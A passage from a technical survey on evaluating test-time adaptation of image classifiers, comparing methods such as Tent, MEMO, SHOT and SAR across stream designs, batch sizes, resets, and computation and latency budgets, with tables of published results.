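In some applications, the user knows when the shift changes. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine can reset the model that day, but there is no such notice when a car drives into fog. A method can also try to detect trouble from the test images, without the evaluator marking the boundaries between shifts. SAR resets itself when its average entropy becomes abnormally low, a sign of collapse. In Niu and colleagues' class-ordered tests on ViT-Base, resetting raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%, with nearly all of the gain on snow and frost. UniTTA's normalization layer compares each image's statistics with those of the shifts it has already seen and can start a new group.

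Resets also limit how far a model can drift, even when they don't coincide with a change in the shift. To separate this effect from the benefit of knowing the boundaries, an evaluator can run the same stream with resets at the true changes, with the same number of resets at random times, and with no resets. If random resets work just as well as resets at the true changes, any benefit came from resetting itself and did not depend on knowing when the shift changed.

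### Small and incomplete samples on devices

A phone or security camera may collect only a few images before its model can adapt. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tests this case by adapting a model on a small set of stored images, then freezing it, including its normalization statistics, for later predictions. A frozen model cannot adapt to each new batch, so accuracies are lower than in most other studies.

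On CIFAR-10-C with severe Gaussian noise, the unadapted ResNet-26 was 26.9% accurate. None of the five methods tested worked well with fewer than 64 images, and Tent and SAR did not improve the model with 512 or fewer. SHOT, the most accurate method, scored 45.3% on the 128 images it adapted to but only 37.1% on the full test set. Scoring a method on the images it adapted to can therefore overstate its accuracy on later ones.

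Another experiment limited the classes available for adaptation. SHOT reached 57.4% on all ten classes after adapting to images from only two, so missing classes did not prevent it from learning about the noise. When the stored images had different corruptions, no method improved the model significantly, and SHOT made it worse on the full test set. The benchmark also combined several corruptions in the same image, such as frost, fog and snow. With three at once, SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 39.1%.

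### Which streams to run

The standard protocol applies one corruption at a time, shuffles the classes and resets the model after each corruption. It allows comparison with most published results and isolates the effect of the corruption. But shuffling also gives batch methods a varied sample of classes, which a video camera would not provide. A ranking from this protocol alone can therefore be badly wrong for uses like video. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent beats LAME by 25 points when the classes are shuffled but loses by 40 when they are correlated.

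Ordered streams are closer to many real uses, but no single ordering represents them all. Fully sorted classes, Dirichlet sampling and runs of 20 images differ in difficulty, so "non-i.i.d." (not independent and identically distributed) is too vague for a results table. An evaluator with recordings from the intended use can measure the average run length $L$ and set $\alpha = 1 - 1/L$. For example, an object that stays in view for four seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives runs of 120 images and an $\alpha$ of about 0.992.

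Four streams are a reasonable minimum for a general comparison. They should contain the same images and start from the same source model:

| Stream | Corruptions | Classes | Reset | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One at a time | Shuffled | After each corruption | Comparison with published results |
| Class-correlated | One at a time | In runs | After each corruption | Effect of class order, compared with the standard stream |
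| Continual | In sequence | Shuffled | Never | Effect of removing resets, compared with the standard stream |
| Mixed | Shuffled together | Shuffled | Never | Effect of mixing shifts, compared with the continual stream |

A single-point method should score the same on all four streams, apart from differences caused by random augmentation, so running one is a useful check on the code. The evaluator should add a stream that combines correlated classes with unannounced changes if the intended use has both, as driving does. The UniTTA results show that these two problems can make each other worse.

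## Running methods on equal numbers of test points

Methods can share a stream and still use very different amounts of it. An evaluator can even this out with any of three designs, which answer different questions:

| Design | What each method may use | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| One point | Only the input it is classifying | Which method gets more out of a single input |
| Whole stream | The current input and all earlier ones | Which method works best when inputs keep arriving |
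| Curve | 1, 8, 64 or more test points in turn | How many test points one method needs to beat another |

A one-point comparison suits MEMO, and a whole-stream comparison suits online Tent, so the ranking in one is a poor predictor of the ranking in the other. Plotting performance against the number of test points takes more runs but covers both situations.

### One test point for every method

As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran Tent with a batch size of 1 and reset the model after each image, so Tent lowered the entropy of the model's prediction on one unaltered image at a time. They also gave Tent the same single-point BN adaptation as MEMO, with a prior strength of 16. The table compares this run with their other results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C column gives mCE, and the other two give error rates.

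| Method | Observed test points | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9% | 100.0% |
| Single-point BN adaptation | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1% | 99.4% |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| Episodic Tent, batch size 1 | 1 | 70.4 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| Episodic Tent, batch size 64 | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0% | 99.7% |
| Online Tent, batch size 64 | About half the test set on average | 54.4 | 57.7% | 99.8% |

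MEMO is 0.5 points better than Tent on ImageNet-C when both use one test point, but online Tent, which uses more, is 15.5 points better than MEMO. Both methods lower the entropy of predictions, so most of the 15.5-point gap probably comes from the extra test points.

The improvement from 70.4 to 64.7 is confounded because the two episodic runs use different normalization statistics. The run on single images keeps 16/17 of the weight on the training statistics, while the run on batches of 64 discards them. This change could explain the whole improvement. Schneider and colleagues report a score of 61.7 for BN adaptation with 64 images and a prior strength of 128, without gradient steps. That is 3.0 points better than episodic Tent with the same number of test points.

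The improvement from 64.7 to 54.4 does not have this confound, and most of it comes from what online Tent learned on earlier batches.

More test points did not always help. On ImageNet-R, episodic Tent was slightly worse with 64 images than with one. On ImageNet-A, the effect is clearer with another ResNet-50 from the same study, which Zhang and colleagues chose for its more robust training. That model's error was 91.9% without adaptation, 90.6% with Tent on single images, 94.7% with Tent on batches of 64, and 89.0% with MEMO.

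MEMO had a lower error than Tent on single images in all 12 combinations of four networks and three test sets. On ImageNet-C, the gap was less than 1 point on the three ResNet-50s but 7.3 points on RVT*-small, where MEMO's error was 40.6 and Tent's was 47.9.

Little of that 7.3-point lead comes from MEMO's particular loss. Zhang and colleagues also ran MEMO on this network with the average of the copies' entropies in place of the entropy of their average prediction. This version scored 41.2, 0.6 points worse than MEMO. The other 6.7 points must come from other differences, such as the 64 copies and the fact that MEMO trains all the parameters while Tent normally trains only the normalization scales and shifts. Running both methods on one test point at a time doesn't remove these differences.

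### How a match becomes unfair

Simply setting the batch size to 1 in Tent's published code would give a misleading result, because Tent would then normalize each image with statistics from that image alone. Schneider and colleagues got an mCE of 117.8 with a slightly milder version of this normalization, so MEMO's mCE would probably be more than 40 points lower than Tent's, for a reason unrelated to either method's loss.

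Some methods have nothing to work with when a batch contains one image. SHOT's information-maximization loss, which the method minimizes, is the average entropy of the predictions minus the entropy of their average. With a single prediction $p_1$, the two terms cancel:

$$H(p_1) - H(p_1) = 0$$

With one test point, the loss is zero whatever the model predicts, so its gradient is also zero. LAME has no neighbouring images to compare, so it returns the unadapted prediction. A table should mark such methods "not applicable" at one test point, because readers would take a score to mean that the method had been tried and failed.

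A streaming method needs a lower learning rate when it runs on smaller batches. Tent makes 64 times as many updates on single images as on batches of 64, and each update uses a noisier gradient. Dividing the learning rate by 64, from 0.00025 to about 0.000004, roughly offsets the extra updates. This is only a starting point, because choosing a learning rate without labels is itself difficult. The problem is smaller for episodic methods, because their updates don't accumulate across batches.

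### Very small batches on a long stream

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* shows what can happen when methods designed for batches of 64 receive only a few images at a time. The table gives accuracies on CCC-Easy, a stream of about 7.5 million images whose corruptions fade gradually into one another. ROID, the basic method, limits drift by mixing the source model's weights back into the adapted model. RDumb restores all the weights at fixed intervals, and ASR, the paper's own method, resets part of the network when it detects a risk of collapse.

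| Method | Batches of 2 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ROID | 0.13% | 16.91% | 49.9% |
| ROID with RDumb | 5.87% | 17.85% | 49.7% |
| ROID with ASR | 6.46% | 25.58% | 51.4% |

With batches of 2 or 4, every adapted model did worse than the unadapted one, even though resets reduced the damage from very small batches. With single images, all the continual methods had an accuracy close to 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The results for batches of 2 and 4 come from one version of the stream, while the unadapted model's accuracy and the results for batches of 64 are averages over nine. This hardly affects the comparison with the unadapted model, because its accuracy varies little between versions.

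The way ASR detects collapse may explain why its lead over RDumb falls from 7.7 points with batches of 4 to 0.6 with batches of 2. ASR averages the model's raw class scores over the batch, converts them to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

$C$ is the negative of the entropy, so it is high when the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. When $C$ rises above its own running average, ASR resets at least half of the layers, starting from the output. Concentrated predictions suggest collapse in a batch of 64 varied images, but a batch of two images contains at most two classes, so $C$ can be about as high for a working model as for a collapsed one.

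Resets can also change the number of observed test points. RDumb normally resets every 1,000 batches, which is 64,000 images with batches of 64 but only 2,000 with batches of 2. On average, a prediction is then based on about 32,000 images in the first case and 1,000 in the second. An evaluator who wants to vary only the batch size should reset after a fixed number of images. ASR's resets do not restart the count, because ASR keeps some layers and uses running averages of earlier weights to guide later updates.

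Discarding what the model has learned can lower its accuracy. On CCC-Hard, the most difficult version of the stream, RDumb was combined with ETA, an entropy-minimization method that skips unreliable images. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. After such a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches, or about 13,700 images, to recover. With ASR, 38% of resets lowered accuracy, but the average loss was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

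### Why TACT barely changes with batch size

TACT's accuracy on ImageNet-R is almost the same with single images as with batches of 128. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* correctly presents this as robustness to batch size. But the result does not show that TACT needs only one test point, because TACT carries information between inputs.

TACT starts with many altered copies of one image and finds the directions $e_1, \dots, e_m$ in which their embeddings vary most. These directions should reflect details that don't determine the class, such as the background or style, so TACT removes them from the image's embedding $z$:

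$$\hat z = z - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (z \cdot e_i)\,e_i$$

This step uses a single test point. TACT also removes the same directions from each class prototype, the vector that the classifier compares with the embedding to score that class. It then averages the trimmed prototypes over all batches so far. If $\hat q_j^{(s)}$ is the trimmed prototype for class $j$ from batch $s$, the prototype that TACT uses after $t$ batches is

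$$\bar q_j = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \hat q_j^{(s)}$$

This average makes TACT a streaming method at every batch size. On the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R, a prediction uses a mean of about 15,000 test points with single images and about 15,060 with batches of 128. The batch-size experiment therefore hardly changed the number of observed test points.

A separate experiment in the paper measures how well TACT performs when it observes only one test point, by trimming the embedding but keeping the original prototypes. Trimming a prototype in an image's own directions cannot change that image's scores, because $\hat z$ has no component in those directions. Any further gain from averaging the prototypes must therefore come from other test inputs.

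| Dataset | No adaptation | Trimmed embedding only | Full TACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 41.83 | 43.21 | 43.59 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.97 | 63.24 | 63.33 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 62.31 | 69.43 | 70.17 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.38 | 67.84 | 71.80 |
| Birdcalls (audio recordings) | 22.74 | 25.91 | 31.14 |

The scores are accuracies, except that CivilComments uses accuracy on the worst-performing group and Birdcalls uses macro F1, which gives every species equal weight. On ImageNet-R, the single-point version achieved 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained. On Birdcalls, it achieved only 3.2 of 8.4, so most of the improvement depended on other recordings. The researchers chose TACT's settings using test labels, so all its gains would probably be somewhat smaller in practice.

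Nguyen, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues designed TIPI because Tent often collapses when batches are small, and they report in *TIPI* that it works with batches of 2. For each image, TIPI finds a tiny alteration that changes the prediction a lot, then trains the model to make the same prediction with and without it. Unlike SHOT's loss, this one is meaningful for a single image. But TIPI keeps its updated weights, so its predictions depend on earlier batches.

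### Remedies for small batches and what they do to the count

*Adapt in the Wild* found that Tent can be much more stable with small batches when the model uses group or layer normalization, because these avoid noisy batch statistics. Tent still needs a suitable learning rate, however. Switching normalization also means using a different source model, and every method in the comparison should then start from that model.

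Stored statistics allow a BN network to process one input at a time. Statistics from training alone add no test points but leave the shift uncorrected. Mixing in the current image's statistics, as in single-point BN adaptation, corrects part of the shift and still uses only one test point. A running average over test images can correct much more, but each prediction depends on all earlier images.

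Gradient accumulation processes inputs one at a time, adds up their gradients, and changes the weights only after $B$ inputs. For Tent's loss, this gives the same update as a batch of $B$, provided the network doesn't use batch statistics, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta H(p_i)$$

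Simple accumulation does not work for the part of SHOT's loss that rewards varied predictions, because that part is the entropy of the average prediction, which requires all $B$ predictions.

A buffer stores the inputs themselves. The model predicts each input when it arrives and trains on the whole group when the buffer is full. *When and Where to Reset Matters* recommends this when inputs arrive one at a time. A buffer takes more memory than accumulated gradients but works with any batch loss, including SHOT's. The immediate predictions still need statistics that don't depend on the unfinished group.

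The table shows the count for an input in the $k$-th group when a streaming method updates after every $B$ inputs and predicts before each update.

| Setup | Observed test points |
|---|---|
| Batch statistics, no remedy | $kB$ |
| Group or layer normalization | $(k-1)B + 1$ |
| Stored training statistics | $(k-1)B + 1$ |
| Running average of test statistics | All inputs so far |
| Gradient accumulation, without batch statistics | $(k-1)B + 1$ |
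| Buffer that delays updates only | $(k-1)B + 1$ |

The average over a long stream hardly changes, so a method with one of these remedies may accept inputs one at a time, but it still belongs with streaming methods in a comparison.

A buffer that delays only updates doesn't help an episodic method, which would discard each update before using it. To benefit from a batch, an episodic method has to delay its predictions until the batch is complete.

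### The whole stream for every method

In a whole-stream comparison, MEMO has to carry information from one image to the next. When Zhang and colleagues tried this by not resetting the model between images, it tended to collapse. These experiments were preliminary and they report no scores, so the result does not rule out a stable streaming version. They suggest training only the BN parameters or penalizing large departures from the source model.

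Results for Tent on RVT*-small support restricting which parameters it trains. When Zhang and colleagues let Tent train all the parameters instead of only the normalization scales and shifts, its ImageNet-C score improved from 46.8 to 44.7 (lower is better), but its ImageNet-R error rose from 50.7% to 74.1%, compared with 52.3% for the unadapted model.

On a BN network, it may be safer to keep resetting MEMO's weights but compute the normalization statistics as a running average over the stream. Each prediction would then depend on all earlier images, as with online Tent, but errors would not build up in the weights. Zhang and colleagues do not report this combination, but it seems promising because Schneider and colleagues found that a running average worked almost as well as statistics from the full test set.

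The ranking of methods can depend on the stream's length and difficulty, so giving every method the same stream does not settle which is better in general. The accuracies below come from *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* and are for a ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C stream has 750,000 images at the highest severity, and the two CCC streams have about 7.5 million each. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over altered copies of an image and restores a few randomly chosen weights to their original values. CMF extends ROID.

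| Method | ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 33.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 35.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| ETA | 43.6% | 43.2% | 0.3% |
| CMF | 48.6% | 49.3% | 0.9% |
| ROID | 48.6% | 49.9% | 12.5% |
| ROID with ASR | 49.5% | 51.4% | 22.2% |

CoTTA nearly doubles the unadapted model's accuracy on ImageNet-C but halves it on CCC-Easy. CMF and ROID are about equally accurate on ImageNet-C, but on CCC-Hard ROID's accuracy is about 14 times CMF's. An evaluator should therefore use a stream about as long as the one expected in practice, or report accuracy at several points along a longer one.

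### Accuracy against the number of observed points

Results from Zhang and colleagues and from Schneider and colleagues already give a rough curve for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Scores are mCE, so lower is better. In the rows for 1, 8 and 64 images, BN adaptation uses a prior strength chosen for that number of images.

| Observed test points | MEMO | BN adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
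| 8 | – | 65.0 | – |
| 64 | – | 61.7 | 64.7 |
| 256 | – | 61.6 | – |
| About 25,000 on average | – | – | 54.4 |
| 50,000 | – | 62.2 | – |

For this network and a steady corruption, the best method depends on how many images are available. MEMO is the best of the three with one image, but BN adaptation is clearly ahead with eight. BN adaptation stops improving at about 64 images, while Tent keeps improving over a long stream. On RVT*-small, however, MEMO stayed ahead of the other two in the tests described earlier.

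Only batch methods can be plotted against batch size. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran BN adaptation and Tent with three batch sizes on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions, at severities 3 and 5. The unadapted model's accuracy was 68.5%. The last two columns assume a full run of 10,000 images, as in their main experiment.

| Batch size | BN adaptation | Tent | Tent's updates | Tent's average observed test points |
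|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.27% | 83.82% | 313 | About 5,000 |
| 128 | 83.35% | 85.06% | 79 | About 5,100 |
| 512 | 83.62% | 84.77% | 20 | About 5,300 |

For BN adaptation, the batch size is the number of observed test points, so its accuracies show how performance changes with that number. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points with the first fourfold increase in batch size and by 0.3 with the second. As the batch size grew, the number of test points Tent observed barely changed, but its number of updates fell by a factor of about 16. Tent's accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128 in 7 of the 12 combinations of corruption and severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha point out that finding the cause would require varying the number of gradient steps separately from the batch size.

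The same study included EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty for changing important weights. EATA is formally a streaming method, but its accuracy differed from that of BN adaptation by only 0.09 points on average over all 75 conditions. This is probably because the study's version skips any image whose prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. EATA would therefore skip almost every image after the first batch and learn very little, however many test points it observed. With 1,000 classes, the minimum similarity is about 0.03, so EATA could still learn from some images at the same threshold.

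Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested a continual stream of 256 batches, with no resets, in blocks of 32 batches per corruption. Two of the six corruptions, Gaussian noise and motion blur, appeared twice, 160 batches apart. Tent did not collapse, and it was more accurate the second time. Its accuracy rose by 2.00 points on Gaussian noise, to 76.37%, and by 0.15 points on motion blur, to 86.67%.

That gain may not come from observing more test points. BN adaptation, which has no memory between batches, had the same accuracy to two decimal places in both blocks for both corruptions. This would be very unlikely with different images, so the second blocks probably repeated the images from the first. If so, Tent was classifying images it had already trained on. A test of longer streams should use new images in the repeated blocks and give the stream's length in images, because 256 batches contain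 16,384 images at a batch size of 64 but 51,200 at a batch size of 200.

A cleaner way to draw the curve for a streaming method is to adapt the model on $n$ images, freeze it along with its normalization statistics, and score it on a separate set with the same shift. Every prediction then uses exactly $n + 1$ test points. The evaluator can repeat this for values of $n$ such as 8, 64, 512 and 4,096. Small values are worth including because Chakrabarty, Sreenivas and Biswas (2023) note in *SATA* that researchers had tested earlier continual methods only with large batches, such as 200, although batches of 10 or 25 would reduce delays.

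An additional run of eight passes over 512 images can separate the effect of extra images from that of extra updates. With batches of 64, it makes 64 updates, the same number as one pass over 4,096 images. If the two models score about the same on the separate set, the additional updates explain the improvement from 512 to 4,096 images. If the model with 4,096 images does better, the new images provide a benefit that longer training on the old ones does not.

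## Charging for computation and waiting

Two methods that use the same number of test points can differ greatly in computation and waiting time, and a method that uses only one can still be slow. MEMO, for example, adapts to a single image but has to make and process 64 copies of it. A batch method delays early inputs until later ones arrive.

### The cost of altered copies

Zhang and colleagues timed several single-point methods on the ordinary ResNet-50, using four Intel Xeon Skylake 6130 CPUs and one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card. The times per image are from the October 2022 version of their paper, and the other two columns are calculated from those times.

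| Method | Seconds per image | Images per second | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point BN adaptation | 0.0252 | 39.7 | 21 minutes |
| Test-time augmentation, 4 copies | 0.0631 | 15.8 | 53 minutes |
| MEMO, 4 copies | 0.1037 | 9.6 | 1.4 hours |
| Test-time augmentation, 64 copies | 0.7742 | 1.3 | 10.8 hours |
| MEMO, 64 copies | 0.9746 | 1.03 | 13.5 hours |

MEMO with 64 copies takes 39 times as long as single-point BN adaptation. Running MEMO on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C would take 42 days on this machine, compared with 26 hours for BN adaptation.

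Little of MEMO's 0.9746 seconds goes into learning. Test-time augmentation with the same number of copies takes 0.7742 seconds, so the gradient step and the final prediction add only about 0.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that making the copies takes most of the time when there are many, and that their code makes them one at a time. Making them in parallel should be much faster, so MEMO's time depends partly on how they wrote the image-processing code.

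MEMO also takes less time with fewer augmented copies of each test point. On ImageNet-R, four or eight copies were enough for a significant gain in accuracy. A fair comparison could therefore report MEMO's accuracy and time at several numbers of copies.

### Waiting for a batch to fill

Suppose inputs arrive one at a time at a steady rate of $r$ per second, and a method predicts only when it has $B$ of them. Input $i$ has to wait for $B-i$ more, which takes $(B-i)/r$ seconds. The first input waits longest, $(B-1)/r$, and the last does not wait at all. The average is

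$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{B-i}{r} = \frac{B-1}{2r}$$

At 30 frames a second with batches of 64, the first image waits 2.1 seconds for the batch to fill, and the average wait is 1.05 seconds, before any computation. A faster graphics card can't shorten these waits. If the inputs arrive at random times at the same average rate, these are the expected waits. If a whole batch arrives at once, the wait is zero.

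The arrival rate therefore determines whether batching or copying is the bigger problem. The last column below uses Zhang and colleagues' timings.

| Images per second | Average wait to fill a batch of 64 | Single-point methods fast enough to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 seconds | BN adaptation, MEMO with 4 or 64 copies |
| 5 | 6.3 seconds | BN adaptation, MEMO with 4 copies |
| 30 | 1.05 seconds | BN adaptation |
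| 1,600 | 0.02 seconds | None |

At one image per second, MEMO with 64 copies takes just under a second per prediction, while a batch method takes more than half a minute on average. At 1,600 images per second, a batch fills almost immediately, but MEMO would need about 1,560 machines like this one.

Smaller batches reduce the wait but give the method fewer test points. At 30 frames a second, reducing the batch size from 64 to eight cuts the average wait from 1.05 seconds to 0.12. In the ResNet-50 results of Schneider and colleagues, the same change raises BN adaptation's mCE by 3.3 points.

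A streaming method that makes a prediction for each input as it arrives doesn't have to wait for more inputs, even if it learns from earlier ones. With batches of one, OriTTA reached 49.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C in tests by Hwang and colleagues, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. But its computing time is uneven because on every 30th image it also trains on 20 images from its memory. Its average time per image therefore understates how long the slowest responses take.

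### When a slow method misses part of the stream

In an ordinary test, the next batch waits until the method has finished with the current one, so a method isn't penalized for being slow. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, instead let batches arrive at a constant rate. While a method is adapting, a copy of the model with the latest adapted weights makes predictions for the batches that arrive, and the method never learns from those batches.

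If a batch arrives every $\gamma$ seconds and the method needs $\delta$ seconds to process one, its relative adaptation speed is

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{\delta}{\gamma} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method adapts to one batch and skips the next $C-1$. For example, a method that takes 2.4 times the interval has $C = 3$, so it adapts to every third batch. The researchers set $\gamma$ to the time that the unadapted model needs for a batch, and they measured $C$ again at every step because some methods take longer on some batches.

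The study tested 15 methods, mainly on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a ResNet-50, batches of 64 (single images for MEMO) and a reset after each corruption. The table gives error rates for nine of the methods and about how many images each could adapt to in a run of 50,000. DDA uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove the corruption from each image.

| Method | Average $C$ | Images available for adaptation | Error, no time limit | Error, timed |
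|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BN adaptation | 1 | 50,000 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 3 | 16,700 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 16,700 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 3 | 16,700 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 6,300 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| TTAC, no queue | 12 | 4,200 | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| MEMO | 54 | 900 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 500 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

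Under this protocol, faster methods adapt on more test points. Tent and SAR receive the same stream, but Tent can learn from more than twice as many images. SAR is 1.1 points better than Tent without a time limit and 1.8 points worse with one.

Single-point methods lose accuracy for a different reason. Missing one image doesn't affect how MEMO adapts to the next, but it can adapt to only one image in 54, and the unadapted model predicts the rest. Since MEMO lowers the error by 5.7 points on the images it adapts to, the expected error is $82.0 - 5.7/54 = 81.9\%$, which matches the measured value. The timed score therefore shows that MEMO is too slow for this stream, but gives almost no information about how well it works on the images it adapts to.

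Missing batches can lower a method's error. SHOT's error fell by 0.8 points when it adapted to a third of the stream. The effect was much larger when the corruptions ran in sequence without resets. Tent's average error over 11 orders of the corruptions then fell from 84.6% to 65.6% under the time limit, and TTAC's fell from 81.8% to 65.1%. Both methods drift when they adapt for too long, and they made fewer updates under the time limit because they are slow. Updating the model less often could give the same benefit without a time limit.

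The ranking also depends on how fast batches arrive. EATA was the best of five methods at every speed. When batches arrived at an eighth of the original speed or slower, SAR was second and SHOT was the worst. At half the original speed or faster, SHOT was second and SAR ranked below Tent.

Running a second copy of the model takes extra hardware, so Alfarra and colleagues also tested a version with only one copy, in which skipped batches get random predictions. BN adaptation still had an error of 66.7%, but EATA's rose to 85.3% and Tent's to 87.0%, both worse than no adaptation.

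### Tempora's three measures

*Tempora* builds on this single-model version and criticizes several features of the earlier protocol. One is that a slower network gets a slower stream, whereas a camera's frame rate doesn't depend on which network processes its images. *Tempora* therefore sets arrival times and deadlines in milliseconds. Another is that the second copy of the model guarantees a prediction for every batch, even when the method being tested is unavailable, without counting the computation that copy uses.

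Rounding up also treats methods with very different running times alike. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds and one that takes 200 both miss half the batches. The faster one is then idle for almost a full interval. *Tempora* adds a buffer that holds the most recent batch until the method is free.

The buffer makes a large difference to AdaBN, a form of BN adaptation that discards the training statistics. AdaBN takes 41.1 milliseconds per batch, just over the 39.9-millisecond interval in the strictest test. It served 50.1% of batches without the buffer and 97.2% with it, but the buffer raised its average response time from 41 to 61 milliseconds.

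The framework has three utility measures, each for a different kind of time limit. Discrete utility is for streams that do not wait, such as surveillance video. Batches that the method misses get no prediction and count as wrong:

$$U_{\text{discrete}} = \alpha \cdot \bar a_{\text{served}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of batches served and $\bar a_{\text{served}}$ is the accuracy on them. In the strictest test, Tent served 41.2% of batches with an accuracy of 40.3%, which gives a utility of 16.6%. The unadapted model served every batch and had a utility of 18.2%.

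Continuous utility is for a user who sends the next batch as soon as the last prediction arrives. Every batch gets a prediction, but a late one is worth less. If $\lambda$ is the time that ordinary prediction takes, $w_i$ the user's wait for batch $i$, and $T$ the wait at which a prediction loses half its value, then

$$U_{\text{continuous}} = \frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{i=1}^{M_b} \frac{a_i}{1 + d_i/(T-\lambda)}, \qquad d_i = \max(0,\, w_i - \lambda)$$

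where $M_b$ is the number of batches and $a_i$ is the accuracy on batch $i$. Tent's wait is about 97 milliseconds because each batch has to wait for the update from the one before. With $\lambda = 39.9$ and $T = 50$ milliseconds, each prediction keeps about 15% of its value, so Tent's accuracy of 42.9% becomes a utility of 6.5%.

Amortised utility is for devices with a total budget for extra computation, such as a drone on battery power. The method adapts until it has used up the budget, and the frozen model then predicts the remaining batches. If the method adapts during a share $\beta$ of the stream,

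$$U_{\text{amortised}} = \beta\,\bar a_{\text{adapt}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar a_{\text{frozen}}$$

### What happened to the rankings

The main experiment compared nine methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using a ResNet-50, batches of 64, and an NVIDIA RTX 4080 graphics card. The table gives average accuracy without a time limit, followed by utility under one setting of each measure. SHOT-IM uses only SHOT's information-maximization loss.

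| Method | Milliseconds per batch | No time limit | Discrete, 39.9 ms between batches | Continuous, $T$ = 200 ms | Amortised, 1 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9% | 16.6% | 31.6% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4% | 18.7% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
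| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4% | 13.5% | 28.2% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1% | 11.5% | 28.1% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1% | 7.8% | 22.4% | 0.4% |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. The researchers then tested the methods on each corruption under 16 time limits, and another method beat CMF in 211 of these 240 evaluations. CMF did worse than the unadapted model in 79 of them. ETA, which never came first without a time limit, came first in 103.

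The count of 211 depends on which time limits the researchers chose, and it includes narrow and wide losses alike. But when CMF lost, it was 15 points behind the winner on average. The untimed ranking closely matched the timed one only when the limits were loose. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.19 with 39.9 milliseconds between batches and 0.97 with 159.6 milliseconds, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

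The very low amortised scores reflect how the methods freeze their BN statistics more than how fast they run or whether their computation was worthwhile. Most of the gradient-based methods discard the BN statistics from training, so when they freeze after a few batches, they have only a poor estimate in their place. Their accuracy after freezing was 0.1%, the same as random guessing. SHOT-IM keeps the training statistics and avoided this problem. When the researchers made ETA keep them too, its utility rose from 0.5% to 22.7% on impulse noise and from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightness.

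### Limits of the timed results

*Tempora* does not count the time it takes to fill a batch, because its batches arrive complete. Alfarra and colleagues' protocol has the same limitation. In the strictest discrete test, 64 images arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, about 1,600 per second, or the output of 53 cameras at 30 frames a second. One such camera would take 2.1 seconds to fill a batch. Even SAR processes one in less than 0.2 seconds, so none of the methods in the table would miss a batch, and nearly all the delay would come from filling it.

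*Tempora* also leaves out MEMO and DDA, on the grounds that their gains are unlikely to make up for their computing time. That is reasonable at 1,600 images per second, but not for a clinic that photographs one patient every few minutes. MEMO's extra second would hardly matter there, while a method that needs a batch might wait hours to fill it.

All the methods ran with default settings and a single random seed. The researchers consider variation between seeds negligible, and Alfarra and colleagues also found little variation over three seeds. The default settings are a more serious limitation. When Alfarra and colleagues ran Tent with four learning rates on four corruptions, its error under the time limit ranged from 55.9% to 60.8%. That 4.9-point range is slightly larger than the increase in error caused by the time limit, which was between 3.7 and 4.7 points.

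But tuning cannot make up for a method being far too slow. In the strictest discrete test, SAR served only 20.6% of batches, so its utility could not have exceeded 20.6% even if every prediction had been correct. AdaBN scored 30.8% in the same test.

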